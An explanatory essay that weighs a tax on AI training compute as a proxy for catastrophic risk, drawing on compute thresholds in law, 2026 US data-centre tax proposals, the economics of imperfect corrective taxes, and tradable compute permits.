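# Training-compute taxes as a proxy for catastrophic AI risk

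## What a tax on training compute is, and what it is meant to price

A tax on training compute is a proposed charge on the computation a company uses to build an artificial intelligence model. Its supporters want developers to pay for the risk that a powerful model will escape its developers' control or help someone kill a great many people, a risk that does not appear in the developers' own accounts. Nobody can measure this risk, so the tax would fall on computation, which data centre operators can measure at least roughly.

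People who take catastrophic AI risk seriously disagree about whether to tax training compute as a proxy for it. Some would rather tax a model's demonstrated capabilities, such as the ability to help with a biological weapon. Others would tax the sale and use of models, and still others would leave compute untaxed. Much of the disagreement is factual, mainly about how closely compute tracks risk and what developers would do to reduce their tax.

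### Training, inference and FLOP

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a procedure that combines them with input text to produce an output. Training sets those numbers. The developer feeds in text broken into tokens (words or pieces of words), compares the model's prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Further rounds of training turn the result into a usable product. Inference is running the finished model, whether for customers or for the developer's own staff. Faivre and Cen (2026) note in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that both activities need the same kind of hardware, which complicates taxing only one of them.

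The unit of count is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind that computer chips perform. Training compute is the total number of such operations behind a model's weights. For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, a rule of thumb gives the total:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Making the guess takes two of the six operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Working out how to correct each parameter afterwards takes roughly four more. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. With 15 trillion training tokens, the figure Faivre and Cen give for Llama 3, the rule yields 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

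Inference requires only the prediction step, so it takes about two operations per parameter per token. A single answer uses a tiny fraction of the compute that training does. But inference would use as much compute as training once the model had processed 45 trillion tokens, three times the number it was trained on, and a popular product can process that many.

At a hypothetical rate of one dollar per 10^18 FLOP, Meta would have owed about $36 million on that run. A real tax would need much more detailed rules for counting compute, such as how to treat failed experiments and models that use only some of their parameters at a time.

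### External cost, and why a catastrophe counts as one

An external cost is harm that falls on people other than those who chose an activity and profit from it. The economist Arthur Pigou described the problem in 1920, with factory smoke as one of his examples. A factory owner pays for coal and wages but not for the harm smoke does to the neighbours, so the factory makes more smoke than it would if the owner bore that harm. A corrective tax, also called a Pigouvian tax, charges the owner for it. In the textbook version, the rate equals the harm from one more unit of smoke, and the owner then decides whether to fit a filter, produce less or pay the tax.

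An AI catastrophe fits this pattern, except that it has not happened and may never happen. The tax is therefore meant to price expected harm, which is the probability of the disaster multiplied by the damage. If a training run added a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion, to use made-up numbers, the expected cost would be $10 million. Other people bear that expected cost as soon as the risk exists, much as pedestrians bear the risk of a reckless driver before any crash.

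The developer bears some of the harm too, since its staff and shareholders are also exposed, but their share is tiny. A company also cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so other people bear any harm beyond that amount, whatever a court orders. Faivre and Cen argue that private firms capture the profits of frontier development, while the low-probability, high-impact risks are spread across society and future generations. Firms leave those risks out when they decide how large a model to train and when to release it.

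Faivre and Cen also count public fear, and the precautions it prompts, as a cost that occurs even if no disaster happens. That seems a weaker ground for taxing compute, because fear depends on news and marketing at least as much as on FLOP. They also observe that developers often benefit from claiming that their models are more powerful than others.

Estimating the expected harm is a harder problem. For catastrophic risk, Faivre and Cen describe capability, probability and expected harm as "inherently speculative", and they cite warnings in the literature against corrective taxes where nobody can estimate the social cost well. I could easily replace my million-to-one figure with one a thousand times larger or smaller, and the arithmetic would still work.

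### The proxy and the target

Even with a perfect estimate of the total danger, policymakers would still have to decide what to tax. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whoever emits it, but the danger from a FLOP depends on what model it trains and how that model is released. Two developers might each use 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, one to train a model with strong virology capabilities and the other to train a model on data with the dangerous biology removed. A compute tax would charge them the same amount. It would also charge the same for a model kept behind a monitored service as for one whose weights anyone can download, if both took the same compute to train.

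A tax on training compute is meant to price the expected cost of an AI catastrophe, which depends on what the model can do, who uses it and how well the developer guards it. Training compute is a measurable proxy that the government taxes in place of that cost.

Faivre and Cen give two conditions for the base of a corrective tax, which is the quantity taxed. It should be the harmful activity or the closest measurable proxy for it, and it should be something the taxpayer can still reduce. Training compute meets the second condition, because a developer can always train less. Whether it is the closest measurable proxy is contested. If it is a poor proxy, the tax will be too low on dangerous models trained with little compute and too high on harmless models trained with a lot.

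Basing a tax or credit on a proxy also encourages firms to change the proxy itself. Faivre and Cen illustrate this with tax credits for AI firms that compensate writers and artists. A credit based on the amount paid would encourage a few large licensing deals, while one based on the number of people paid would encourage many very small payments. By the same logic, a tax on FLOP rewards a developer for using fewer FLOP, which may or may not produce a safer model.

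### Compute thresholds already in law

Legislators have already adopted training compute as a rough sign of danger, though they use it to trigger duties and charge nothing for it.

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider may contest the classification, and the European Commission can also apply it to a model below the threshold.

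President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report their training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the federal government. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, so the drafters evidently thought that the danger per FLOP depends on what a model is trained on. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

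California's SB 53, a frontier AI law signed in 2025, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Developers of models above that threshold must publish information about them and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. By the rule of thumb, Llama 3.1 405B is above the European threshold and below the American ones.

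Before SB 53 passed, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and urged policymakers to build in ways to revise the numbers or replace the metric.

A tax on training compute relies more heavily on the metric than a threshold does. With a threshold at 10^26 FLOP, a training run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP triggers nothing, while runs of 1.1 × 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP trigger identical duties. At a hypothetical rate of $1 per 10^18 FLOP, a tax would charge the three runs $90 million, $110 million and $1 billion. Unlike the threshold, the tax gives a developer already past 10^26 FLOP a reason to stop training sooner. But setting a price for each extra FLOP requires estimating how much danger it adds. Setting a threshold only requires judging which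 models deserve a closer look, and that closer look can then correct the initial judgment. A pure compute tax allows no such correction, because the bill depends only on the FLOP count.

A compute tax can be combined with a threshold. A government could exempt the first 10^26 FLOP of a training run and tax only the excess. If it instead taxed the whole run once the total passed the threshold, the bill would jump at that point. Economists call such a jump a notch, and it would give developers a strong reason to stop just below the threshold.

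### The American tax proposals of 2026

Taxing AI became a political issue in the United States during 2026, but for reasons other than catastrophic risk. The proposal with the strongest political backing comes from Senator Ron Wyden, who is due to chair the Senate's tax-writing committee from 2027. In August the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) outlined an excise, at a low single-digit rate, on the gross receipts of data-centre operators. The stated grounds were "higher energy prices, drained resources, and workforce upheaval". Draft legislation followed, and the title of the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), dated 23 October, has the same emphasis. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026), the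 draft leaves the rate blank but would charge more for data centres that serve the largest cloud companies.

Wyden's tax would probably still make training somewhat more expensive. A company that trains models in its own data centre makes no sale to tax, so the committee staff proposed estimating its receipts from the data centre's running costs. At a hypothetical rate of 3 per cent, the tax would add $15 million to the cost of a training run that used $500 million of data-centre services, and the same amount to the cost of $500 million of file storage. The staff had not decided how to treat data centres abroad.

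Senator Elizabeth Warren's case for taxing AI data centres rests on household power bills and on sharing the gains from AI more widely (Jacobs, *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*). Virginia, unlike Congress, has enacted a tax. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026) describes it as the nation's first excise on data-centre electricity, passed in a compromise that kept the state's sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment. The table lists the other main proposals, drawn from Mayer Brown, Faivre and Cen, and Leddy's round-up, *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*.

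| Proposal | Form | What the bill depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Wyden (draft bill) | Excise on data-centre operators | Gross receipts |
| Gallego (white paper) | 10% excise on data centres | Gross revenue |
| Moreno (bill) | Excise that cancels state and local incentives | Incentives received |
| Warren (op-ed) | Excise on data centres | Energy use |
| Salinas (bill) | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, for data centres over 1 megawatt | Electricity use |
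| Virginia (enacted) | Excise on data centres | Electricity use |
| Warner (bill) | No bonus depreciation for AI data centres | Investment in equipment |
| Casar (bill) | Tax on tokens | Tokens, at a rate linked to unemployment |
| Sanders (bill) | One-time tax on large AI companies | Company stock |

Senator Mark Warner has proposed a tax change for AI data centres and a separate, non-tax measure for dangerous models. His *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* would stop AI data centres from using bonus depreciation, which lets a business deduct the full cost of equipment at once, and would make operators report their electricity and water use. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes the second measure, part of the same package, as the first federal mandate for access to frontier models before their release.

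Representative Greg Casar's token tax comes closest in form to a corrective tax, because it charges by the unit and ties the rate to a measure of harm. However, the harm is unemployment rather than catastrophic risk.

Mayer Brown thinks none of the federal measures is likely to pass on its own, though Congress could fold some into a larger bill. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) describes removing existing tax breaks as an easier target than Wyden's excise. Both firms advise businesses that would have to pay, so they have reason to make new taxes sound imminent.

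None of the taxes in the table charges for training FLOP, and none prices catastrophic risk. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel mention global security among lawmakers' worries and list a tax on the computing power used for training among the leading ideas, but they name no bill that contains one. These surveys deal mainly with the United States, so they may have missed a draft elsewhere. Faivre and Cen class catastrophic risk as an external cost, but their detailed designs address only lost jobs and the strain that data centres put on power and water. They also suggest frontier training compute as a possible tax base, but the purpose they give is to fund regulators.

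## How economists judge a tax on a stand-in for harm

Governments often base taxes and benefits on something they can observe because they cannot observe what they care about. Akerlof (1978) called this tagging in *The economics of "tagging" as applied to the optimal income tax*, which dealt with welfare programmes. These programmes use characteristics such as age, employment status or having a woman as head of the household to identify groups that are needy on average, and treat those groups differently. This lets a government pay relatively high benefits while keeping marginal tax rates relatively low, because it does not have to pay the same benefits to everyone.

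Akerlof compared tagging with a negative income tax, a single schedule under which people with low incomes receive money instead of paying tax. A tagged benefit, such as one for single mothers, may give families a reason to split up to collect more, but some versions of the negative income tax do not. Tagging also treats people with similar incomes differently, whereas a negative income tax treats them alike.

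A compute tax would use training compute as the tag for dangerous models. A good welfare tag, such as age for a pension, is hard to change. But a corrective tax works only if developers change the taxed quantity, and they can cut training compute without building safer models.

### Taxing the harm or something near it

Under what economists call the principle of targeting, a tax should fall on the harm itself or the closest thing to it. Plott (1966), in *Externalities and Corrective Taxes*, criticised Pigou and later writers for taxing a factory's product. Plott argued that, except under restrictive conditions, the tax should fall on the factory's smoke or, in some cases, on the input that generates it. Training compute is an input of this kind.

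Agnar Sandmo extended the idea in 1975 to an economy in which the government also taxes goods to raise revenue. He found that the harm changes the tax formula only for the good that causes it. *Is There a Principle of Targeting in Environmental Taxation?* disputes this, finding that the result does not hold once one accounts for the cost to the economy of raising public money through distorting taxes. This dispute affects the exact tax rate but gives no reason to tax something only loosely related to the harm.

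*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models AI's effect on jobs. In the model, a firm that automates a task keeps the whole cost saving but bears only a fraction of the lost consumer spending, because the rest falls on its rivals. A tax on capital income lowers the firm's profits but doesn't change how many tasks it automates, while a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss that falls on rivals, does. For the same reason, a tax on AI developers' profits could fail to change their decisions about training dangerous models.

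There is also a respectable case for indirect taxes. Green and Sheshinski (1976), in *Direct Versus Indirect Remedies for Externalities*, started from the fact that people who buy the same good may cause different amounts of harm with it. The ideal tax would charge each of them a different rate, but that may be too costly to run. If the government must charge everyone the same rate, it can sometimes do better by taxing or subsidising a related good. Green and Sheshinski constructed an example in which the best policy uses only indirect taxes, although direct ones are available. This might happen if the most harmful users buy a lot of a companion product and other people buy little of it. To defend a compute tax on these grounds, one would have to show that developers of dangerous models differ from other developers in how much compute they buy, or in how they respond to its price.

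### Three invented models

Suppose a government charges $2 million per 10^24 FLOP, and three developers each plan to train one model. All the figures below are invented.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Expected harm | Tax | Tax minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | 5 × 10^26 | $1,000m | $1,000m | 0 |
| Benign large model | 10^26 | $50m | $200m | +$150m |
| Small biological model | 2 × 10^24 | $200m | $4m | −$196m |

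The frontier developer pays a tax exactly equal to its model's expected harm. The developer of the benign model pays four times what it should, and the developer of the biological model pays 2 per cent of what it should. Total revenue is $1,204 million and total expected harm is $1,250 million, so an official who looked only at the totals would think the tax was nearly perfect.

These errors change which models developers build. Suppose the benign model would earn its developer $100 million before tax. Society would gain from the model because its expected harm is only $50 million, but a $200 million tax bill stops the developer from building it. If the biological model would earn $10 million, its developer pays the $4 million tax and goes ahead, although the expected harm is twenty times the profit.

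### The best single rate

*Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing* (Diamond 1973) works out how high a tax should be when everyone must pay the same rate, for congested facilities such as roads, where some users cause more harm than others. *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing* (Struyven 2012), a set of MIT course notes, goes through the derivation.

A unit of compute is 10^24 FLOP, with price p and tax t. Developer i buys a_i units, and each extra unit causes external harm e_i. When the tax rises slightly, the developer's purchases change by a_i′, which is normally negative.

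A developer keeps buying until the last unit is worth only p + t to it. Supplying that unit costs society p in resources and e_i in harm. If the developer gives it up, society therefore loses net value of t and avoids harm of e_i. The tax payment itself drops out, because the government hands the revenue back. Adding up over all developers gives the effect on welfare, W, of a slightly higher tax:

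W′(t) = Σ (t − e_i) × a_i′

The best rate is the one at which this equals zero:

t* = Σ (e_i × a_i′) / Σ a_i′

The best uniform tax is an average of the harm each developer causes per unit of compute, weighted by how much each would cut back in response to the tax. A developer that would train the same model at any price gets no weight, however dangerous the model is, because the tax would not change the developer's behavior.

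In the invented example, the harm per unit is $2 million for the frontier model, $0.5 million for the benign one and $100 million for the biological one. Suppose those figures stay constant as the models shrink. If all three developers would cut their compute by the same percentage, the best rate is the average of the three figures with weights of 500, 100 and 2, which is about $2.08 million and close to the $2 million rate. If only the benign developer would cut back, the best rate falls to $0.5 million, and if only the biological developer would, it rises to $100 million. The total harm is the same in all three cases, so even with a perfect estimate of total risk, a government cannot set the rate without also knowing which developers would respond.

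### R² as a score for a tax base

Diamond's formula gives the best tax rate for a chosen base but does not measure how good the base is. *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies* (Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues, 2020) provides a simple way to measure this. An economist estimates the harm from one unit of each product in a set, then fits a straight line that predicts the harm from the taxed trait. The R² of that regression is the share of the variation in harm that the line accounts for. Under certain assumptions, it also equals the share of the ideal tax's welfare gain that the best tax on the trait would achieve.

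This is because the damage from a wrong tax grows with the square of the error. Doubling the error on a product changes twice as many decisions and doubles the average loss from each mistaken one. Ordinary regression picks the line with the smallest sum of squared errors, so that line is also the best tax schedule. Jacobsen and colleagues measure both gains against a uniform tax equal to the average harm, so R² is not a comparison with having no tax.

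In the 2018 working-paper version of their study, Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues applied the method to cars. American fuel-economy rules rely on an old laboratory test, although the government has a more accurate one. The old ratings predict the new ones with an R² of about 0.97, so the outdated test does little damage. Ignoring how far each type of car travels before its owner scraps it does much more damage, because fuel economy alone predicts lifetime carbon emissions with an R² of only 0.29. By that estimate, the rules capture between a quarter and a third of the gain from a policy that also accounted for how long cars last.

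The method depends on these assumptions:

- The market is competitive, has no other failure for the tax to make worse, and gets the revenue back in lump sums.
- The harm from a unit of each product stays the same after the tax arrives.
- Demand responds in a straight line over the relevant range of taxes, and so do production costs, if they change at all.
- Buyers of under-taxed products respond to price no more or less strongly than buyers of over-taxed ones.
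- Products that are close substitutes do not tend to have similar tax errors.
- Technology stands still, and no products enter or leave the market.

Frontier AI fits the assumptions behind R² poorly, because a few companies dominate the industry, the technology keeps changing, and developers constantly redesign their products. Jacobsen and colleagues show that some violations of these assumptions bias R² in a known direction, so it can still serve as a bound. They also find that random errors in measuring harm make R² too low. With AI, R² could instead be too high. If experts guess how dangerous a model is partly from its training compute, compute will predict their guesses well even if it doesn't predict actual danger.

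The three invented models give a high R² of 0.89, even though the tax charges the biological developer only 2 per cent of the harm. R² is high mostly because the frontier model is far from the others in both compute and harm. If the expected harm from the biological model is raised from $200 million to $1,000 million, R² drops to 0.11. With so few models and such uncertain harms, one guess can determine whether the tax base looks good or useless.

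The result depends just as much on how developers are assumed to respond to the tax. If an extra $1 million of tax discourages all three projects equally, the $2 million rate removes about 94 per cent of the welfare loss that would occur with no tax. But $1 million is trivial to a frontier developer and may be a lot to a small laboratory. If developers instead respond to the tax as a share of their compute budgets, the same bill has 250 times as much effect on the biological project as on the frontier one, and the tax removes only about 12 per cent of the loss. The harms and tax bills are the same in both calculations, but the error on the small model counts for much more in the second.

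### Fuel taxes and dirty cars

Economists have better data on cars than anyone has on AI catastrophes, and the results for a uniform tax are discouraging. Cars differ widely in how much local pollution they emit per gallon of petrol. In *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation*, Knittel and Sandler (2018) found that the best possible fuel taxes remove less than a third of the deadweight loss (the value society loses because people drive the wrong amounts in the wrong cars) from that pollution.

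Knittel and Sandler's 2013 working paper, *The Welfare Impact of Indirect Pigouvian Taxation*, uses about 120 million records from California's compulsory smog checks, which include odometer readings, to estimate how drivers responded to fuel prices between 1998 and 2008. Drivers of dirtier cars responded more. For the quarter of cars that emitted the most nitrogen oxides, a 10 per cent rise in the fuel price cut the distance driven by 2.9 per cent over two years. For the second- and third-dirtiest quarters the cuts were 1.6 and 0.6 per cent, and for the cleanest quarter the distance rose by 0.4 per cent.

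This is the favourable case in Diamond's formula, because the worst polluters get the largest weights. The strong response from dirty cars made the best uniform tax about 50 per cent higher than one based on average pollution, and it raised the health benefit per gallon saved by about 90 per cent. Even so, the best uniform tax removed only around 30 per cent of the deadweight loss over the whole period, and 25 per cent in the second half, because it charged clean cars too much and dirty cars too little.

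Knittel and Sandler also derive a formula for how much loss remains. If all drivers have the same demand and pollution per mile follows a lognormal distribution (most cars fairly clean, with a long tail of very dirty ones), the best uniform tax leaves this share of the original loss:

share remaining = 1 − e^(−σ²)

Here σ measures how widely pollution per mile varies, on a logarithmic scale. Removing 30 per cent of the loss corresponds to a σ of about 1.1, at which a car one standard deviation dirtier than the typical one pollutes about three times as much per mile. If a FLOP one standard deviation more dangerous than the typical one were ten times as dangerous, the tax would leave more than 99 per cent of the loss in place, according to the formula. This shows how quickly a single tax rate becomes less effective as harm per unit becomes more uneven, but it is not a forecast for AI, where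 a handful of companies buy much of the compute and demand is far from uniform.

Varying the tax can help if it varies with the right thing. Separate fuel taxes for each Californian county would have removed less than 5 percentage points more of the loss. Scrapping the dirtiest tenth of cars would have cut the remaining loss by 14 points. The largest gains came from varying the tax by type of car, especially by age. A compute tax could likewise charge more for models trained on biological data, for which the Biden order set a lower reporting threshold. Collecting the full $200 million from the small biological model would require a rate fifty times the standard one.

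### When taxing the proxy breaks the link

Compute may correlate only weakly with danger even before anyone taxes it. A tax can also make a good proxy worse, as payers find ways to reduce the measured quantity without reducing the harm.

The frontier developer owes $1,000 million on 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If it found a way to build an equally dangerous model with only 10^26 counted FLOP, its tax would fall to $200 million, but the expected harm would still be $1,000 million. R² across the three models would fall from 0.89 to about 0.13. The developer would be willing to spend up to $800 million on the change, so society could also lose most of that money and get no extra safety.

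An R² measured before the tax cannot show whether developers would respond by separating compute from danger, because it is based on choices they made when they had no tax reason to do so. Even a perfect correlation in that data could weaken under the tax if separating the two is cheap. Jacobsen and colleagues rule this out by assuming that harm per product does not respond to the tax and that firms do not redesign their products. Those assumptions are reasonable for comparing two laboratory tests of the same cars, but they exclude much of what a developer facing a billion-dollar tax bill would try.

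A proxy can be weakly correlated with what it stands for and still be hard to manipulate. Age, for example, is an imperfect guide to need, but people cannot change it to collect a benefit. A proxy's fragility depends on what payers could change and how much that would cost them. Both depend on exactly how the tax base is worded. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on the electricity a data centre uses encourages it to use less, while a tax on the capacity it reserves encourages steadier demand. Similarly, a charge on the final training run would encourage developers to move work out of that run, while a charge on all the compute behind a model would not. How closely compute tracks danger today is a separate empirical question from how easily developers could weaken that correlation.

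### Why a small, badly aimed tax can still beat none

A small enough tax on compute can still help, even if every developer pays the same rate and compute correlates poorly with harm. At t = 0, Diamond's expression for W′(t) reduces to the harm avoided when developers cut back slightly, which is positive if all of them cause some harm and none responds by buying more. Developers barely wanted the first FLOP they give up, so almost nothing is lost, while society avoids the full harm those FLOP would have caused.

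The argument is sound, but it depends on two conditions. First, the harm must be net of any benefits that training a model brings to outsiders and that the developer cannot charge for, since these weaken the case for the tax. Second, the tax must reduce the more harmful activity, not just the less harmful. Knittel and Sandler note that if owners of dirty cars drove more when fuel became more expensive, while owners of clean cars cut back sharply, the best policy might be to subsidise petrol. Similarly, if a compute tax led the benign developer to drop its large model and train a second small biological one, expected harm from that developer would rise from $50 million to $200 million.

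People who pay a tax may also react to each other. Struyven's notes include an example from Diamond in which two drivers harm each other, yet the best toll is zero. The first driver responds to the price, while the second cares mostly about congestion. A toll makes the first driver drive less, so the second drives more, which hurts the first. Diamond concluded that the best charge is lower when the people who cause the most harm care little about price and a lot about congestion. AI developers watch one another too. If a tax made cautious companies train less, a reckless rival might slow down because it felt less pressure, or speed up to take their customers, and the theory doesn't predict which.

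Collection costs can also wipe out the gain from a very small tax, and a tax set too high can be worse than none. If each developer's response stays constant as the tax rises, the welfare gain before collection costs is proportional to t* × t − t²/2, where t is the tax rate and t* is the best rate. The gain peaks at t* and falls to zero at twice that rate. With equal percentage responses in the three-model example, any tax below about $4.15 million per 10^24 FLOP would beat no tax before collection costs, and $2 million would be close to the best rate. If only the benign developer responded, the limit would be $1 million, and a $2 million tax would be worse than none.

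## The case for taxing training compute

The case for taxing compute because of catastrophic risk has to be pieced together from arguments for similar policies. The public debate over compute taxes, including Albrecht's *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, is mostly about automation. Researchers who write about compute and catastrophe mostly prefer slightly different policies, such as using compute to trigger safety tests or creating a market in permits. Their arguments provide most of the case for the tax, but also raise some objections that its defenders have to answer.

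### Why regulators like compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give six reasons for regulators to use training compute.

The most important and most disputed premise is that risk rises with training compute, at least loosely. Researchers have found regularities, called scaling laws, in which loss (a measure of a model's prediction error) falls as training compute increases. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong goals.

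Compute is also easy to count. An Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations, so anyone who knows the number of chips, how long they ran and how heavily they were used can calculate the total. Developers can estimate it before they start, and have good reason to, because a large run costs millions of dollars. A cloud provider can then check the figure without seeing the model's design or training data.

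Heim and Koessler also think compute is hard to fake. With a given training method, a developer that uses less compute gets a weaker model. By contrast, a developer can make a model do badly on a benchmark without reducing its real abilities.

Finally, the tax would fall on companies that can afford it. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute for a 10^26 FLOP training run costs about $70 million at 2024 rental prices. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. A tax office would therefore have few returns to check.

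A government would also have some leverage over anyone who refused to pay. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* points out that very few companies can make advanced chips or the machines used to produce them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* suggests making access to the latest chips conditional on joining a safety regime, and a government could also make access conditional on paying the tax. Faivre and Cen note that the US Congress can pass a tax by simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other AI legislation can face a filibuster.

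### From a filter to a price

Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, because compute imperfectly predicts loss, which imperfectly predicts capabilities, which imperfectly predict risk. They would use it as an initial filter. Developers would report and test models above a threshold, and the test results would determine which safeguards the law requires. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues reach the same conclusion in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, as does Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*.

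Heim and Koessler add that the cruder a proxy is, the less costly and less definitive the requirement attached to it should be. A reporting form meets that standard, but a tax bill of several hundred million dollars does not.

Their paper makes two concessions that could help the case for a tax. They accept heavier use of a compute threshold if it is high enough to affect only a handful of well-resourced companies. They also accept precautionary measures based on compute alone, provided the developer can drop them if tests show they are unnecessary. For a tax, the equivalent would be a refund after such tests.

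Even with a refund, the government would need to know how much expected harm each extra FLOP adds. The table shows three invented relationships, each starting from an expected harm of $100 million at 10^26 FLOP. The last two columns give the average harm added by each extra 10^24 FLOP, which is roughly the corrective tax the government should charge for it.

| Effect of ten times more compute on expected harm | Added harm per 10^24 FLOP, from 10^26 to 10^27 | Added harm per 10^24 FLOP, from 10^27 to 10^28 |
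|---|---|---|
| Adds $100m | $0.11m | $0.011m |
| Multiplies it by 10 | $1m | $1m |
| Multiplies it by 100 | $11m | $110m |

A threshold at 10^26 FLOP would cover the same models in all three cases. But the right tax on the largest models differs by a factor of 10,000 across the cases, and the rate should fall with scale in one case and rise in another. Scaling laws can't be used to tell which case is closest to the truth, because they relate compute to loss, not to expected harm in dollars.

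Heim and Koessler's claim that compute is hard to fake applies to a fixed training method. They treat better methods as natural progress rather than circumvention, which is reasonable for a reporting rule. Under a tax, though, developers would make some of those improvements to reduce what they owe.

They also recommend counting only pre-training, the long initial run on bulk data, partly because later fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute when they wrote. Under a tax, developers could exploit this by moving compute from pre-training to later stages. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute a developer spends upstream of the final system, including compute spent on a large model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one, as in distillation. A defender of the tax should prefer this broader count, even though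 it is harder to audit.

### Charging before anyone sells anything

Some catastrophic harms don't depend on a model being sold, so a tax on sales might collect nothing before they happened. A foreign intelligence service could steal the model's weights the week after training ends. The developer could lose control of the model while using it internally. Or the developer could publish the weights, after which nobody can recall them and there may be no sale to tax.

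Faivre and Cen find it more natural to charge close to the customer if harm grows with use, but they think the charge should fall on the upstream activity if the harm arises in production and is hard to reverse. One of their examples is the mere fact that someone is training a large model.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) builds a similar idea into a model of a laboratory that divides its compute among training stronger models, doing safety research and serving customers. It assumes that training a stronger model is dangerous in itself, so part of the risk comes with each gain in capability, however fast the gains arrive. The assumption is not a finding, but it supports taxing training compute.

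If each step up in capability carries its own risk, a tax that only delays the step doesn't remove that risk. Delay would help if the laboratory used the time for safety research, which reduces every later hazard in the paper's model. In the paper's reference case, safety research gets 5 per cent of the compute and work on stronger models gets 50 per cent. A government could exempt safety research from the tax, but developers would then have a reason to describe ordinary research as safety work.

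The upstream argument supports taxing early more strongly than it supports taxing compute. A government could test a model for dangerous capabilities as soon as training ended and base the tax on the results, which would still be before most cases of theft, internal use and open release. But a compute tax would also cover dangers that arise during training, and the developer would know the bill before committing to the run. Under a capability tax, the developer would have to guess the bill, because Heim and Koessler consider forecasts of a model's capabilities highly unreliable.

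Faivre and Cen themselves suggest addressing the dangers of large models with taxes on excess or windfall profits, because they expect companies to restructure around any compute cut-off. But they concede that profit taxes do not charge companies for each additional unit of a particular harm. A developer that made no profit would also owe nothing, even if its model were very dangerous.

### Tradable permits

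In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (World Economic Forum, February 2026), Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, proposes pricing compute through permits. His precedent is the European Union's carbon market. It opened in 2005 with too many permits, and its prices crashed. Regulators later tightened the cap, and by his figures the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47 per cent.

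Under Christoph's scheme, a regulator decides which training runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds and other signs of capability, and caps the total compute available for them in a given period. Developers need permits for the compute they use, and can buy them at auction or trade them with each other. The regulator enforces the rules through random audits and escalating penalties. Christoph would spend the auction revenue on audits, evaluation and safety work in countries that lack them.

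The number of permits each developer needs also depends on a risk multiplier, which the regulator sets using independent evaluations. Suppose two developers each plan a run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and the regulator gives the more careful one a multiplier of 0.5 and the other 1.5. They would need permits for 2 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^26 FLOP. At a hypothetical price of $0.5 million per 10^24 FLOP, they would pay $100 million and $300 million. The less careful developer would save money by matching its rival's safeguards if doing so cost less than $200 million. A flat compute tax would give neither developer a reason to improve its safeguards.

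The article is short and omits much of what the scheme would need to work, including the multiplier's range and who would set it. Developers need permits before training, when evaluators have no model to test, so the multiplier would have to be based on the developer's earlier models or promised safeguards, or be adjusted after training. The cap is also ambiguous, since permits for 10^27 FLOP would cover 2 × 10^27 FLOP of actual training if every developer earned a multiplier of 0.5. Christoph acknowledges the problems of defining high-stakes runs, stopping developers from splitting their work to stay under the threshold, and keeping monitoring from turning into state surveillance.

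In a permit market with very few buyers, a large developer could also buy up permits to keep a rival from training, whereas a tax lets anyone train who pays the rate. But a cap limits total compute directly, while a government that sets a tax has to guess how much developers will cut back.

Christoph concludes that "imperfect pricing still outperforms no pricing at all." That is too strong, because a price set far above the best rate can do more harm than no price at all.

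*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) describes a different permit scheme and lists a tax on each company's FLOP as another option, but its aim is to make AI more efficient. A more efficiently trained model can be just as dangerous, so the paper's argument for permits adds little to the argument based on catastrophic risk.

### The best version of the tax

The strongest version of the tax combining these elements would count all upstream compute but exempt the first 10^26 FLOP behind each model. This exemption would protect universities and start-ups and partly answer Faivre and Cen's worry that a tax on any kind of training would discourage useful adaptation of existing models. A company adapting someone else's model would also get credit for compute on which the original developer had already paid tax.

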